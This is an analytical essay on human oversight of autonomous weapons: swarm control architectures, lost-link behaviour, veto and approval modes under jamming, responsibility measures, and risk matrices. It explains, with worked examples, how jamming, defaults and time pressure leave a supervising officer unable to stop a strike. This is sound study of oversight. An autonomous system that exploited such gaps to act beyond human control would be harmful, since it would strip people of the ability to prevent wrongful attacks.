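The formula N<sub>h</sub> = N<sub>v</sub> + N<sub>p</sub> + 1 gives the number of people (N<sub>h</sub>) needed to operate N<sub>v</sub> vehicles carrying N<sub>p</sub> payloads, including one safety officer. A drone with one missile needs three people. In 2016 the US military tested a swarm of 103 small Perdix surveillance drones, which would require 207 people if each carried one payload. A swarm is attractive largely because it needs far fewer, so its commanders have to direct the group instead of each machine. According to *Swarm Robotics* (2020), a study from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament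 research institute, planners first requested a flight plan for every Perdix drone. Because the drones choose their own paths in flight, the planners had to learn to specify a "box" of airspace instead.

In *Commanding the Swarm*, Scharre (2015) distinguishes four ways a swarm can reach decisions, which differ in where a person can step in.

Under central control, the machines send their information to one planner, which assigns each of them a task. A person can intervene through the planner, and an order to stop reaches every machine that the planner can reach. Central control requires a lot of bandwidth, and an enemy who destroys the planner may cripple the group. UNIDIR describes a remedy in which another machine takes over, for instance the one with the lowest tail number or the one flying highest. The human commander's orders then have to reach the new planner.

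Under hierarchical control, "squad leaders" direct small groups of machines and take orders from controllers above them. A person can command the whole force or a single squad, and could hold back the drones near a village while the others continue. Squad leaders can react quickly to what is near them, but orders from above take longer to arrive as the force grows. In a large force, a squad might act before an order to stop reaches it.

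In coordination by consensus, the machines exchange messages and agree on a plan by vote or auction. In a simple auction, each drone might bid its distance from a target, and the nearest one gets the task. A person can intervene beforehand, by removing a target from the list or penalizing attacks near houses in the calculation, or afterwards, if the winning drone must ask for consent before it fires. While the machines are settling on a plan, no single machine controls the decision, so a person has no obvious place to send an objection.

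In emergent coordination, machines don't send each other direct messages. Each machine follows its own rules and reacts to its neighbours, as starlings do in a flock, or to changes that others have made to their surroundings, as termites do when they build. People influence the swarm mostly by choosing the rules. Scharre also suggests simulated "pheromones", digital markers that would attract the swarm to targets and repel it from threats. An enemy can't disrupt this coordination by jamming direct messages between machines, but the commander can't predict particular actions and can change the rules in flight only if the machines have receivers.

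UNIDIR separates how a human order reaches the machines from how the machines then coordinate, whereas this classification combines the two. An operator may broadcast one order to the whole swarm and leave each robot to work out its part. Or each robot may carry a library of programmed behaviours, such as "search" or "track", from which the operator selects. The library makes the swarm more predictable, except in situations that no programmed behaviour fits.

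UNIDIR ranks central control as more predictable and decentralised control as more resilient. Its researchers derived these relative rankings by reasoning about the designs, at a time when they knew of no military swarm in operational use. The trade-off is still plausible, and it complicates oversight. If a swarm can survive the loss of any one drone, shutting down a single drone won't halt the rest, and if a broadcast order to stop reaches only 95 of 100 drones, the other five carry on.

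The way a swarm coordinates doesn't determine who decides to fire. Scharre proposes that one person monitor the vehicles' condition, another set goals, and a third approve high-risk actions such as the use of force. Drones could then fly like a flock of birds and still be in approval mode for firing. The person approving might still be unable to give each request proper attention.

### When the link fails

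A link consists of an uplink, which carries commands to the aircraft, and a downlink, which returns pictures and status. CFI Notebook's *Lost Link*, a guide for student pilots, counts the failure of either as a lost link. A slow link can also use up the decision window. Boulanin and colleagues put the delay between a user's decision and the machine's response at between milliseconds and minutes. If an alert takes ten seconds to reach the officer and a veto takes ten seconds to return, a thirty-second countdown leaves the officer ten seconds to decide.

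Designers have to decide in advance what a weapon does when communication fails. This is its lost-link behaviour, and there are four main options.

- *Return.* The drone flies back to a set place. This abandons the attack and may save the aircraft, but a missile already in flight can't come home.
- *Wait.* The drone circles until the link recovers. This keeps the attack possible while the officer's knowledge of the area goes out of date. Because fuel runs out, waiting also needs a second instruction for what comes next.
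- *Self-destruct.* The drone destroys itself, which prevents both the attack and the capture of its technology. The wreckage lands on whoever is below.
- *Continue.* The drone carries on with its mission. For a camera drone this means more photographs. For a weapon it may mean an attack that nobody can stop.

"Continue" is ambiguous because a weapon could continue to fly without continuing to attack. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, recommends treating these as separate permissions. A weapon under jamming might lose its permission to engage but keep its permission to navigate, track an object, relay data or return to a designated area.

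*UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*, from George Mason University's work with the MITRE Corporation, observes that manufacturers have made different choices about what an unmanned aircraft does when its control link is lost, which makes its behavior harder for air traffic controllers to predict. DeltaQuad's manual page *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger* explains that the Evo Tactical continues a planned mission by default, because crews who switch on its stealth function expect to lose contact. On a civil drone that Topcon supports, the operator must choose one of three lost-link procedures every time the aircraft is switched on. The DeltaQuad default is reasonable for its purpose, but a crew could fly for months without thinking about it. Having to choose before each flight makes the operator consider that day's mission, which is much more important for a weapon than for a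 survey drone.

### A weapon in veto mode under jamming

Suppose the drone in the farming district is documented as operating in veto mode. When its software selects an object, the drone alerts the officer and fires thirty seconds later unless it receives a veto. If it loses its link, it is set to continue operating, including carrying out attacks. The enemy starts jamming as the drone enters the district.

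The software selects a warm vehicle. If the jamming blocks both directions, the officer sees nothing and the drone fires when the countdown ends. If it blocks only the uplink, the officer watches the countdown and sends a veto that never arrives. If it blocks only the downlink, the officer could still stop the drone but doesn't know that it has selected a target.

When jamming cuts the link, the last person to influence the decision is whoever set the weapon's lost-link behaviour. That may have been the commander that morning, or an engineer two years earlier who did not know where it would be used. The weapon attacks by default, and the officer cannot intervene. It is in unsupervised mode for as long as the jamming lasts. On paper, the officer still holds the decision in every case, and the weapon's documents still describe a human on the loop. Boulanin and colleagues therefore advise planners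 to expect that an adversary can force a change in how people and weapons interact.

Jamming has the opposite effect in approval mode. No consent can get through, so the drone doesn't fire unless its lost-link behaviour waives the need for consent. Engineers could make a veto-mode drone equally cautious by having it listen for a regular signal confirming that the link works, and hold its fire once the signal stops. The signal would show only that the radio works, not that anyone is at the console. "Veto mode" is therefore an incomplete description of a weapon that depends on radio, because it doesn't specify the weapon's mode when the link is down. This hardly matters for a ship's gun whose crew controls it by cable.

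Firlej and Taeihagh report that the 2012 version of the American directive required a weapon to seek further input or end the engagement if it could not complete the engagement in line with its operator's intentions. If the link is jammed in both directions, the weapon cannot seek input, so it can only end the engagement.

Commanders object that if weapons stop attacking when they lose contact, an enemy will jam constantly and be safe. The Modern War Institute essay replies that full authority to attack on poor evidence doesn't defeat the jamming and "simply converts uncertainty into permission". It would allow exceptions for certain classes of target whose identification several independent onboard sensors can support. That answers the objection fairly well for a warship on an empty sea. In the farming district, agreement among the sensors would make it more likely that the object is a launcher,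 but someone would still need to have judged, before the link failed, whether people might be living beside it.

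## How affordances and architecture together limit oversight

Whether an officer can prevent a wrongful attack depends on the display, the controls, the default and the link together. To work out what each contributes, we first need to know what a supervisor needs to do the job. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and that a supervisor is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

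- *Causal power.* The supervisor can make a difference to the outcome that matters. An officer who can only watch a missile fall has none.
- *Epistemic access.* The supervisor knows enough to act: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would do.
- *Self-control.* The supervisor can choose any of the available courses of action and carry it through. Exhaustion can remove this ability, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
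- *Fitting intentions.* The supervisor wants to reduce the risk, and weighs it sensibly against whatever else is at stake.

Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, so they equate effectiveness with moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. If they are right, an officer who lacks causal power, knowledge or self-control is a weak safeguard and cannot fairly be blamed for the attack. All four conditions come in degrees, and "effective" means effective enough for the setting. Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough, which is a large part of the dispute over weapons.

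The causal power that Sterz and colleagues require rules out "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does nothing, which Gaver would call a false affordance. An unattractive option, such as shutting down an air-defence battery during a raid, is still a real one. Sterz and colleagues also count a split-second reflex as a decision, as when a factory worker slams the stop button because a robot is about to injure someone. That seems right for factories, where stopping usually does little harm. But an air-defence officer who stops an interception by reflex may let a real missile through, so reflexes are a poorer substitute for knowledge in air defence.

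Knowledge also requires more than being right by luck. In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Devitt (2021) imagines a soldier in a tank who is about to fire at a building when the data feed reports people walking past it. The enemy has faked the feed, but by coincidence there really are people outside. The soldier's belief is true and reasonable, but he or she would have believed the same thing if the street had been empty. Devitt applies a test from the philosopher Robert Nozick, under which a person knows something only if they would not believe it if it were false. A belief based on a four-minute-old picture fails this test even if nothing in the field has moved, because the operator would see the same picture if something had.

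### Tracking and tracing

Nozick's test also underlies a broader account of control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) ask when a whole arrangement of people and machines is under meaningful human control. They adapt the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. From this they derive two necessary conditions for such control.

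The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that it would behave differently if either were different. One example of a failure is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but researchers found that it was relying on snow, which was in most of the wolf pictures. Similarly, a launcher detector that had learned to recognise camouflage netting could pass its trials and then attack hay that a farmer had covered with netting.

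The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and to recognize that others may rightly hold them accountable for those effects. This person need not be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely when the crash happens, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

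Tracing can fail even if everyone is competent and well-meaning. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No one both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use. To prevent this, users have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make that check possible.

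This puts Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven between Peter Asaro and Roorda. Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, requires a human decision close in time to each attack. Roorda thinks that commanders who properly follow NATO's existing targeting procedures keep enough control without such a decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can work at a distance, but doubt that procedures suffice, since ordering a general to assess a weapon does not make the general able to do it. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to assess before using an autonomous weapon, including whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether staff could deactivate it immediately, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software.

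A weapon could meet both the tracking and tracing conditions with nobody supervising it. Devitt asks whether it would be moral for a projectile to abort by itself when a child walks into the targeted building. Such a weapon would track human reasons better than one that continued its attack, even though no supervisor had intervened. Meeting the two conditions doesn't guarantee good conduct either. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the weapon as under meaningful human control, because it does what the commander wants and the commander is plainly culpable.

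### What each part of the design supplies

Affordances and architecture contribute differently to these conditions.

| Condition | What affordances supply | What control architecture supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A veto or abort control that works and that the officer can find | A default, a deadline and a link that let the command arrive in time |
| Epistemic access | Sensor evidence, warning of the next attack, a true picture of the weapon's state | Time to use the evidence, and alerts that reach the person who decides |
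| Self-control | Controls that a person under stress can still operate | A share of the decisions that keeps a person alert without swamping them |
| Fitting intentions | Very little | A little, by not giving one person conflicting duties |
| Tracking | Settings through which a commander can state limits and change them | A route by which new facts or orders reach the weapon before it fires |
| Tracing | Information from which users can learn what the weapon can and cannot do | A division of decisions that gives one person both the understanding and the responsibility |

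Intentions are the hardest condition to fit into the table. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) accepts that designers may be unable to stop people with bad or conflicting motives, but suggests that satisfying work makes good motives more likely. Rules can also weaken good motives. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may let a doubtful output stand if they expect to have trouble explaining the override. Training can help with all four of their conditions, but it can't replace missing hardware, such as a radio receiver on a missile.

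A supervisor needs all of the conditions at once, so having more of one does not make up for the lack of another. A sharper camera will not prevent a strike on a grain truck if the drone fires before a veto can reach it. An officer who has an hour to approve or reject a strike still cannot judge it properly from an out-of-date picture, and a longer wait will not help.

An officer in approval mode who cannot see the target can always refuse, which prevents a wrongful attack. This is a real advantage of approval mode, but it doesn't give the officer any more information about the target. An officer who refuses everything isn't judging attacks, and a force that bought the weapon to stop incoming missiles will not accept that for long.

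Some features strengthen one condition for oversight while weakening another. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, with seven seconds in each to choose from a list of six actions. The software either left all six available or greyed out bad ones to leave four, two or one. Participants with a single option were faster and more often right. But after a final emergency in which every action led to a crash, they felt less responsible for the crash, felt they had contributed less to it, and felt less well informed. Participants with two, four or six options did not differ significantly in accuracy or felt responsibility.

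The gain in accuracy is to be expected, since the software never removed the right answer in the first nine rounds. The participants were not drone crews, and Faas and colleagues measured participants' sense of responsibility rather than their actual responsibility. Still, the single-option screen looks much like a weapon console that proposes one target and offers an "approve" button. One important difference is that rejecting all the actions could not save the drone, which is probably why participants did so in fewer than one decision in fifty. Refusing a strike does spare the target, so it is a real option if the officer knows enough to see when to refuse.

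### An invented example: eight tracks in thirty seconds

The next example uses invented figures to show how the speed and quality of a check interact with the default. A radar post is following eight tracks, which are air defence records of moving objects and are unrelated to the tracking condition. Software marks all eight as hostile at the same moment. Each mark has a 5% chance of being wrong, for instance because the object is a civilian aircraft. The officer has a decision window of 30 seconds for the whole group. Checking one track takes 10 seconds and has an 80% chance of catching a wrong mark. The officer approves every checked track that is a genuine threat, and never approves a track without checking it.

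In unsupervised mode, the weapon attacks all eight, and the expected number of wrongful attacks is 8 × 0.05 = 0.40.

In veto mode, the officer has time to check three tracks. The officer misses a wrong mark one time in five, so these three tracks contribute 3 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.03 wrongful attacks. The weapon attacks the five unchecked tracks by default, which adds 5 × 0.05 = 0.25, for a total of 0.28.

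In approval mode, the three checked tracks again contribute 0.03, and the weapon does not engage the other five. On average, 95% of those five are real threats, so 5 × 0.95 = 4.75 real threats go unengaged.

The table varies one or two assumptions at a time. The first three columns of results give expected wrongful attacks.

| Situation | Tracks checked | Unsupervised | Veto | Approval | Real threats unengaged in approval mode |
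|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-second checks | 3 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 4.75 |
| 5-second checks | 6 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 1.90 |
| 5-second checks that catch only 40% of errors | 6 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 1.90 |
| 10-second checks that catch every error | 3 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0 | 4.75 |
| 10-second checks, with 20 seconds lost to a slow link | 1 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 6.65 |
| 10-second checks, with an 80-second window | 8 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

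The unsupervised column stays the same however good the display is, because the officer can't act on what it shows. In veto mode, a better display helps only with the tracks the officer reaches. Even a perfect check leaves 0.25 wrongful attacks, because five tracks go unexamined. Engineers could reduce that number only by speeding up the checks, lengthening the window, adding officers, improving the software's marks or changing the default.

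In approval mode, faster checks double the expected wrongful attacks from 0.03 to 0.06. About one approved attack in a hundred is still wrongful, but the officer has time to approve twice as many. The results are worse if faster checks are also less accurate. If a simpler display halves both the time a check takes and the share of errors the officer catches, wrongful attacks stay at 0.28 in veto mode and rise to 0.18 in approval mode.

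With 80 seconds, the officer can check every track, so the choice between veto and approval mode no longer matters. The mode affects only the tracks that nobody checks. If the officer checks *k* of *n* tracks and the error rate is *e*, veto mode produces (*n* − *k*) × *e* more wrongful attacks than approval mode, while approval mode leaves (*n* − *k*) × (1 − *e*) real threats unengaged. A buyer therefore can't tell how much oversight a weapon in veto mode allows without knowing how many targets may appear at once.

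The two expressions also show how many real threats approval mode, the safer default, leaves unengaged for each wrongful attack it prevents. At an error rate of 5%, the number is 19, whichever check the officer uses. On a ship under missile attack, many commanders would think that too many. If half the warm objects in a farming district were ordinary trucks, approval mode would leave one launcher unengaged for each truck spared, and it might still be possible to attack the launcher the next day.

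The calculation overstates how well a real officer would perform because it assumes one who never tires, panics or trusts the software too much. It also gives only the average number of errors. If one fault in the identification software causes all the errors, the average in unsupervised mode is still 0.40, but the weapon makes either no errors or eight at once.

### Measuring the human share of a decision

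In the example, the officer's influence on each attack follows from assumptions. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, present a way to calculate such influence from data or from a model of the system. They measure *causal* responsibility, which is how much a person contributes to outcomes, rather than the duties that an employer or a court assigns.

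Their measure uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. If an outcome *Z* has possible values with probabilities *p*, its entropy is

H(Z) = −Σ p log<sub>2</sub> p

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. The human share of responsibility is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y<sub>1</sub>…Y<sub>m</sub>, Y<sub>a</sub>, Y<sub>s</sub>) / H(Z)

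Here *Z* is the action the whole system carries out, Y<sub>1</sub> to Y<sub>m</sub> are the machine's sensor readings, Y<sub>a</sub> is its analysis of them, and Y<sub>s</sub> is the action it selects. The numerator is the uncertainty about *Z* that remains once all the machine's variables are known, which Douer and Meyer attribute to the person. The person's share is 0 if the machine's variables completely determine *Z* and 1 if they carry no information about it.

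For a weapon whose software labels objects as targets or non-targets (*Y*) and whose officer makes the final decision, the formula reduces to H(Z | Y) / H(Z). Suppose the software labels half of all objects as targets, and the officer follows 90% of the labels of each kind. The weapon then attacks half the objects overall, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Given the label, the outcome has a 90% chance of matching it, so H(Z | Y) is 0.47 bits and the officer's share is 47%. If the officer follows 99% of the labels of each kind, the share falls to 8%.

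Douer and Meyer then modelled a rational officer who combines the machine's label with independent information. The officer's share depends mainly on the sensitivity of the officer and the machine, meaning how well each can tell targets from other objects. When the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the officer, the officer's share falls below 20%, and beyond three times it is close to zero. The main exception arises when the officer and the designers weigh mistakes very differently. For example, an officer who is far more concerned about hitting civilians than the designers were has good reason to discount the machine's labels, and the officer's share can then reach 40–50% even if the machine is much more sensitive. Douer and Meyer conclude that requiring a human in the loop does not by itself secure meaningful human control.

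They also found that weapons in approval and veto mode can receive the same score, because the officer has the final say in both. But their model leaves out time, as they acknowledge, and the two modes can differ greatly when time is short. Suppose that, in addition to the eight tracks, the radar marks eight others as harmless, and nobody attacks those. With 80 seconds to check everything, the officer's share is 12% in both modes. With 30 seconds, it is 6% in veto mode and 69% in approval mode.

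The 69% is not reassuring, because most of it comes from uncertainty about which three tracks the officer reached and little of it from the officer's judgment. If the software decides the order in which the officer sees the tracks, that order is one of the machine's variables, and the share in approval mode drops to about 7%. The officer who has time to check every track does the best work but scores only 12%. The formula also gives 100% to an officer who decides by tossing a coin and 0% to one who always does the opposite of what the machine recommends. It measures how far a person's choices depart from what the machine's variables predict, so it can help identify officers who simply approve the machine's recommendations, but it does not measure how good the oversight is.

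*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested the predictions in two experiments. In the first, 60 students sorted rectangles into long and short ones, which stood for defective and intact factory goods, while a red or green light showed how a machine had classified each one. Some students had an easier task, which made them more accurate, and every student worked with both an accurate machine and a less accurate one. When accurate students used the less accurate machine, the model predicted a human share of responsibility of 87%, and the share measured from their choices was 85%. When both student and machine were less accurate, the predicted share was 69% and the measured share 77%. When both were accurate, the predicted share was 47% and the measured share 60%. The prediction was far too low for less accurate students with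 an accurate machine, at 12% compared with a measured 46%. The second experiment repeated that condition with 30 students and measured 43%.

These students overrated their own ability and relied too little on the machine, so they did worse than if they had always obeyed the light. More human influence made the decisions worse, so a designer who tried to maximise the score could end up with more wrongful attacks. The task was also very unlike combat. Each rectangle stayed on the screen for 30 seconds, while the officer in the invented example has 30 seconds for all eight tracks.

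The measure assumes that people and machines behave in a stable way over time, but learning, fatigue or a change in enemy tactics would break that assumption. It also needs probabilities, which investigators can't obtain from a single attack. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) therefore added two measures for single events in which a person chose the action. The first compares the person's final estimate of the situation with two others, one based only on the machine's information and one based only on the person's own. The closer the final estimate is to the machine-only estimate, the smaller the human share of responsibility. The second measures how reasonable the chosen action was. It divides the probability that a sensible person with the same information would choose that action by the probability that they would choose the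 best available one. Investigators would have to reconstruct what the officer knew and how the officer valued each outcome, which may be hard after a strike that took thirty seconds.

*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) instead uses a causal model of the system to compare an action with an alternative. This is closer to what an inquiry would ask, which is whether the attack would have happened if the officer had acted differently. However, the answer depends on which alternative is chosen. In veto mode, a veto would have prevented the attack on any of the five unchecked tracks, but the officer had no time to find out which of them needed one.

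## From limited oversight to risk of harm

How much weak oversight matters depends on how likely the weapon is to cause harm and how severe that harm could be. Blanchard and colleagues call this combination "risk magnitude". A drone that nobody can stop may be less dangerous over an empty desert than a closely supervised one over a crowded market.

### Where the risk comes from

Blanchard and colleagues apply four determinants of risk from climate science to weapons. A heatwave is a hazard, but the number of deaths also depends on how many people work outdoors (exposure) and how many live in badly ventilated housing (vulnerability). *A framework for complex climate change risk assessment* (Simpson, Mach and colleagues, 2021) added a fourth determinant, how people respond. Each determinant consists of "drivers", the features that raise or lower it.

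| Determinant | Meaning | Drivers for an autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Whatever could cause the harm | Autonomy, target recognition, payload, range, flight time, weakness against hacking |
| Exposure | People and things within reach | Civilians, friendly troops, bridges, power plants, groundwater |
| Vulnerability | Whatever makes them easier to harm | Civilians who cannot leave, patients who depend on medical devices, badly trained crews |
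| Response | Measures that reduce the risk | Remote deactivation, geographic limits, time limits, warnings, audits, liability rules |

Engineers determine much of a weapon's hazard when they design it. A drone that chooses its own targets is more hazardous than one that only chooses its own route, and a cluster munition is more hazardous than a warhead with a small blast. Exposure depends more on the commander, who decides when to use the weapon, because the same drone puts more people at risk in a town on market day.

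Carrying enough fuel for nine hours of flight adds to a weapon's hazard, while a software limit of forty minutes is a response to that hazard. A smaller fuel tank would limit flight time more dependably, because software can fail and a crew can change its settings.

Remote deactivation deserves credit as a response only as far as the display, the decision window and the link let an officer use it.

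Responses to a risk can also create risks, as Simpson and colleagues emphasise. Growing crops for fuel may reduce emissions but displace food crops. A radio link that lets an officer stop a drone may also let an enemy hack it. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, considers cutting the link to prevent this and calls that a strange choice. Malware could still get in during maintenance, and without the link nobody could retake control.

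Drivers of risk can combine in three ways. They *aggregate* when independent drivers add to the total, as when a drone carries a large warhead and a road happens to be busy. They *compound* when one makes another more harmful. For example, poor target recognition does more harm on a long flight because the drone examines more objects and has more chances to be wrong. They *cascade* when one sets off another, as when jamming blocks a veto, the drone hits a power station, and a hospital loses electricity. A checklist that scores each driver separately would miss most of the danger when drivers compound or cascade.

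### Rating one drone

Blanchard and colleagues propose a five-by-five matrix for turning these judgments into a rating. All four determinants affect severity, while likelihood depends mainly on hazard and response.

| Severity | 0–20% likely | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Serious | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
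| Moderate | Negligible | Low | High | High | High |
| Light | Negligible | Negligible | Low | High | High |
| Minimal | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

Suppose the drone in the farming district carries four missiles, searches for nine hours and may attack anywhere within range. Analysts estimate a 4% chance of a wrongful strike per mission, and the commander plans thirty missions in a month. If the missions are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful strike that month is 1 − 0.96<sup>30</sup>, or 71%. The analysts class the possible harm as major because a village is nearby, so the risk is extreme.

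Engineers then reduce the load to one missile, draw a boundary that excludes the village, and limit each search to forty minutes. The chance of a wrongful strike falls to 0.5% per mission, or 14% over the month, and the analysts lower the severity rating to "serious".

Few people living in the district would call a one-in-seven chance of serious harm negligible. The lowest column is too wide, since it covers every probability from almost zero to 20%. Blanchard and colleagues offer their categories as an illustration and the matrix as a starting point, but a usable version would need much finer divisions at the low end.

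It would also need a stated period. If the analysts had entered the original drone's 4% chance per mission instead of its 71% chance per month, its rating would have been low instead of extreme. A manufacturer could get a better rating by choosing a shorter period.

The rating should also reflect how much the analysts know. Blanchard and colleagues follow the risk researcher Terje Aven in grading this background knowledge as strong, medium or weak, based on the available data, the soundness of the assumptions, the accuracy of the models and the agreement among experts. Weak knowledge in effect moves an event one column to the right. In their example, wrongful targeting with an estimated likelihood below 20% and weak knowledge behind the estimate could rank equally with an adversarial attack that has a likelihood of 20–40% and strong knowledge.

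This changes the modified drone's rating from negligible to high. The change would be reasonable if the 0.5% estimate came from fifty test missions without a wrongful strike, because a drone that makes a wrongful strike in 5% of missions would still have about an 8% chance of passing that test. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 0.5%, testers would need about 600 missions without a wrongful strike, in conditions like those in the district.

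### How much damage before anyone intervenes

An estimate of severity has to account for how long a fault can continue. Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a failing system could do before a person corrects it. That harm increases with the power and number of the system's munitions, its rate of fire, the area it can reach and the delay before correction.

The control architecture determines much of that delay. In approval mode, the officer can withhold consent after one bad strike. In veto mode, the weapon may strike again while the officer is working out what went wrong. In unsupervised mode, it can continue until it runs out of ammunition or the mission ends.

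Scharre compares four weapons that hunt radars, two real and two hypothetical, and supposes that all of them use the same faulty targeting software.

| Weapon | Human decision | What the fault could cause |
|---|---|---|
| HARM, a missile that flies for about four and a half minutes | An operator launches it at a known or likely radar | One wrongful strike, within a small area |
| Harpy, a munition that circles for over two and a half hours | An operator launches it into an area | One wrongful strike, anywhere in a wide area |
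| Drone in approval mode | An operator approves each radar | One wrongful strike before the operator can stop the rest |
| Unsupervised drone | An operator launches it once | A wrongful strike with every missile it carries |

The software is equally bad in all four, but the possible harm differs greatly. HARM and Harpy can each hit only one wrong target, but Harpy has far more time and space to find one. The operator can decline to launch more Harpies but may be unable to recall those already in the air.

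The comparison depends on an operator in approval mode noticing the fault. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a repair tag covered the light that would have shown that a valve was closed, and the indicator for another valve was broken. Operators took eight minutes to discover the first problem and two hours and twenty minutes to discover the second. A weapon's display can likewise prolong a failure by hiding it, even if the stop control works.

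Three Mile Island is a standard example of what the sociologist Charles Perrow called a "normal accident". In a complex system whose parts affect one another quickly, small faults combine in ways that nobody predicted, and people have little time to react. Scharre argues that such accidents are rare but inevitable over a long enough period. Even rigorous testing leaves 0.1 to 0.5 errors per thousand lines of software. The F-35 fighter's software has roughly 20 million lines, so it would contain about 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most would presumably be harmless, but testers cannot try every combination of circumstances to find the harmful ones.

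### One mistake across a fleet

Copies of the same software usually share the same faults. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight American F-22 fighters suffered a total computer failure when they crossed the international date line. Testing had not revealed the fault.

Scharre therefore argues that militaries should assess the combined damage potential of all weapons of one type in use at the same time. People also make mistakes, but thousands of people are very unlikely to make exactly the same one.

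Suppose a force has 100 drones, each with a 1% chance of making one wrongful strike on a given day. If the faults are independent, the expected number of wrongful strikes is one, and the chance of ten or more is less than one in a million. If a shared fault makes all the drones fail together, the expected number is still one, but there is a 1% chance of 100 wrongful strikes.

The matrix is a poor way to compare these two cases. In the independent case, the chance of at least one wrongful strike is 63%. If analysts class that harm as moderate, the matrix rates the risk as high. In the shared case, the harm is major but its likelihood is only 1%, so the matrix rates the risk as low. The fleet that could carry out 100 wrongful strikes in a day therefore gets the better rating, although both fleets have the same expected number of wrongful strikes. Assessors need to consider the worst plausible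 day separately.

Differences in judgment among human supervisors offer less protection if they all depend on the same software. A hundred officers who each approve one drone's attacks may all accept the same misidentification, particularly if their displays leave out the same evidence. They could still stop the attacks once one of them notices the error and warns the others, an advantage over 100 unsupervised drones.

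Even a small error rate can also lead to many deaths if a weapon is used in enough encounters. Scharre considers a weapon with a one-in-10,000 chance of attacking friendly forces in any encounter. A major campaign may involve millions of encounters, and one million would produce an average of 100 such attacks.

### What machine learning adds

Older autonomous weapons follow explicit rules written by engineers, while many newer ones use machine learning, in which software learns to recognise targets from examples. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue that machine learning creates risks that older regulations do not address. They consider early versions of Harpy predictable because their tracking functions were simple. Predictability makes a wrongful strike less likely but doesn't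 reduce the damage potential that Scharre describes.

Learned software can be *brittle*, meaning that its performance drops sharply in conditions unlike its training examples, even when a person would consider the difference irrelevant. A model that learned to recognise vehicles in forests might misidentify them in a desert. More varied training does not always prevent this. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a weapon that trains on many landscapes but undergoes field tests only in temperate parts of Europe. As engineers repeatedly adjust it to do well in those tests, it may get worse in tropical landscapes that its training included, in which case the tests would make it look more reliable than it is.

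The software is also *opaque*, because engineers often cannot tell which features of an image led to a result. Scharre cites an experiment in which image classifiers reported more than 99.6% confidence that pictures showed animals or other objects, where people saw static or wavy lines. A supervisor who waits for the software to report low confidence would miss such errors.

Performance can also *drift* after deployment. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) gives the example of a change in uniforms, which could make it harder for a weapon to recognise combatants. In the farming district, the enemy might cover its launchers with a new kind of netting, or farmers might buy new trucks. Background knowledge that was strong in spring could therefore weaken by autumn, even if nobody has altered the drone.

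These arguments rest mostly on known weaknesses of civilian AI and on hypothetical scenarios, so they are not evidence of how often fielded weapons fail. That uncertainty is a reason to grade the background knowledge as weak. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose stricter scrutiny for any system that cannot function without machine learning, poses these risks, and helps to select targets or apply force with some autonomy. This would include some decision support systems, even when a person approves each attack.

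They also want shared international testing standards that set minimum performance in unfamiliar conditions and require monitoring after deployment. They prioritize performance in realistic conditions over explanations of how the software works. That priority is sensible for estimating an error rate, but an officer who must judge one warm object still needs evidence about that object.

### Disputed scores and military benefits

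Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that two competent regulators could give the same drone different scores, and warn that manufacturers and armed forces may stop taking the ratings seriously if they seem arbitrary. Risk estimates for the space shuttle also varied. After *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. NASA lost *Columbia* fewer than 100 missions later, which suggests that the engineers were closer.

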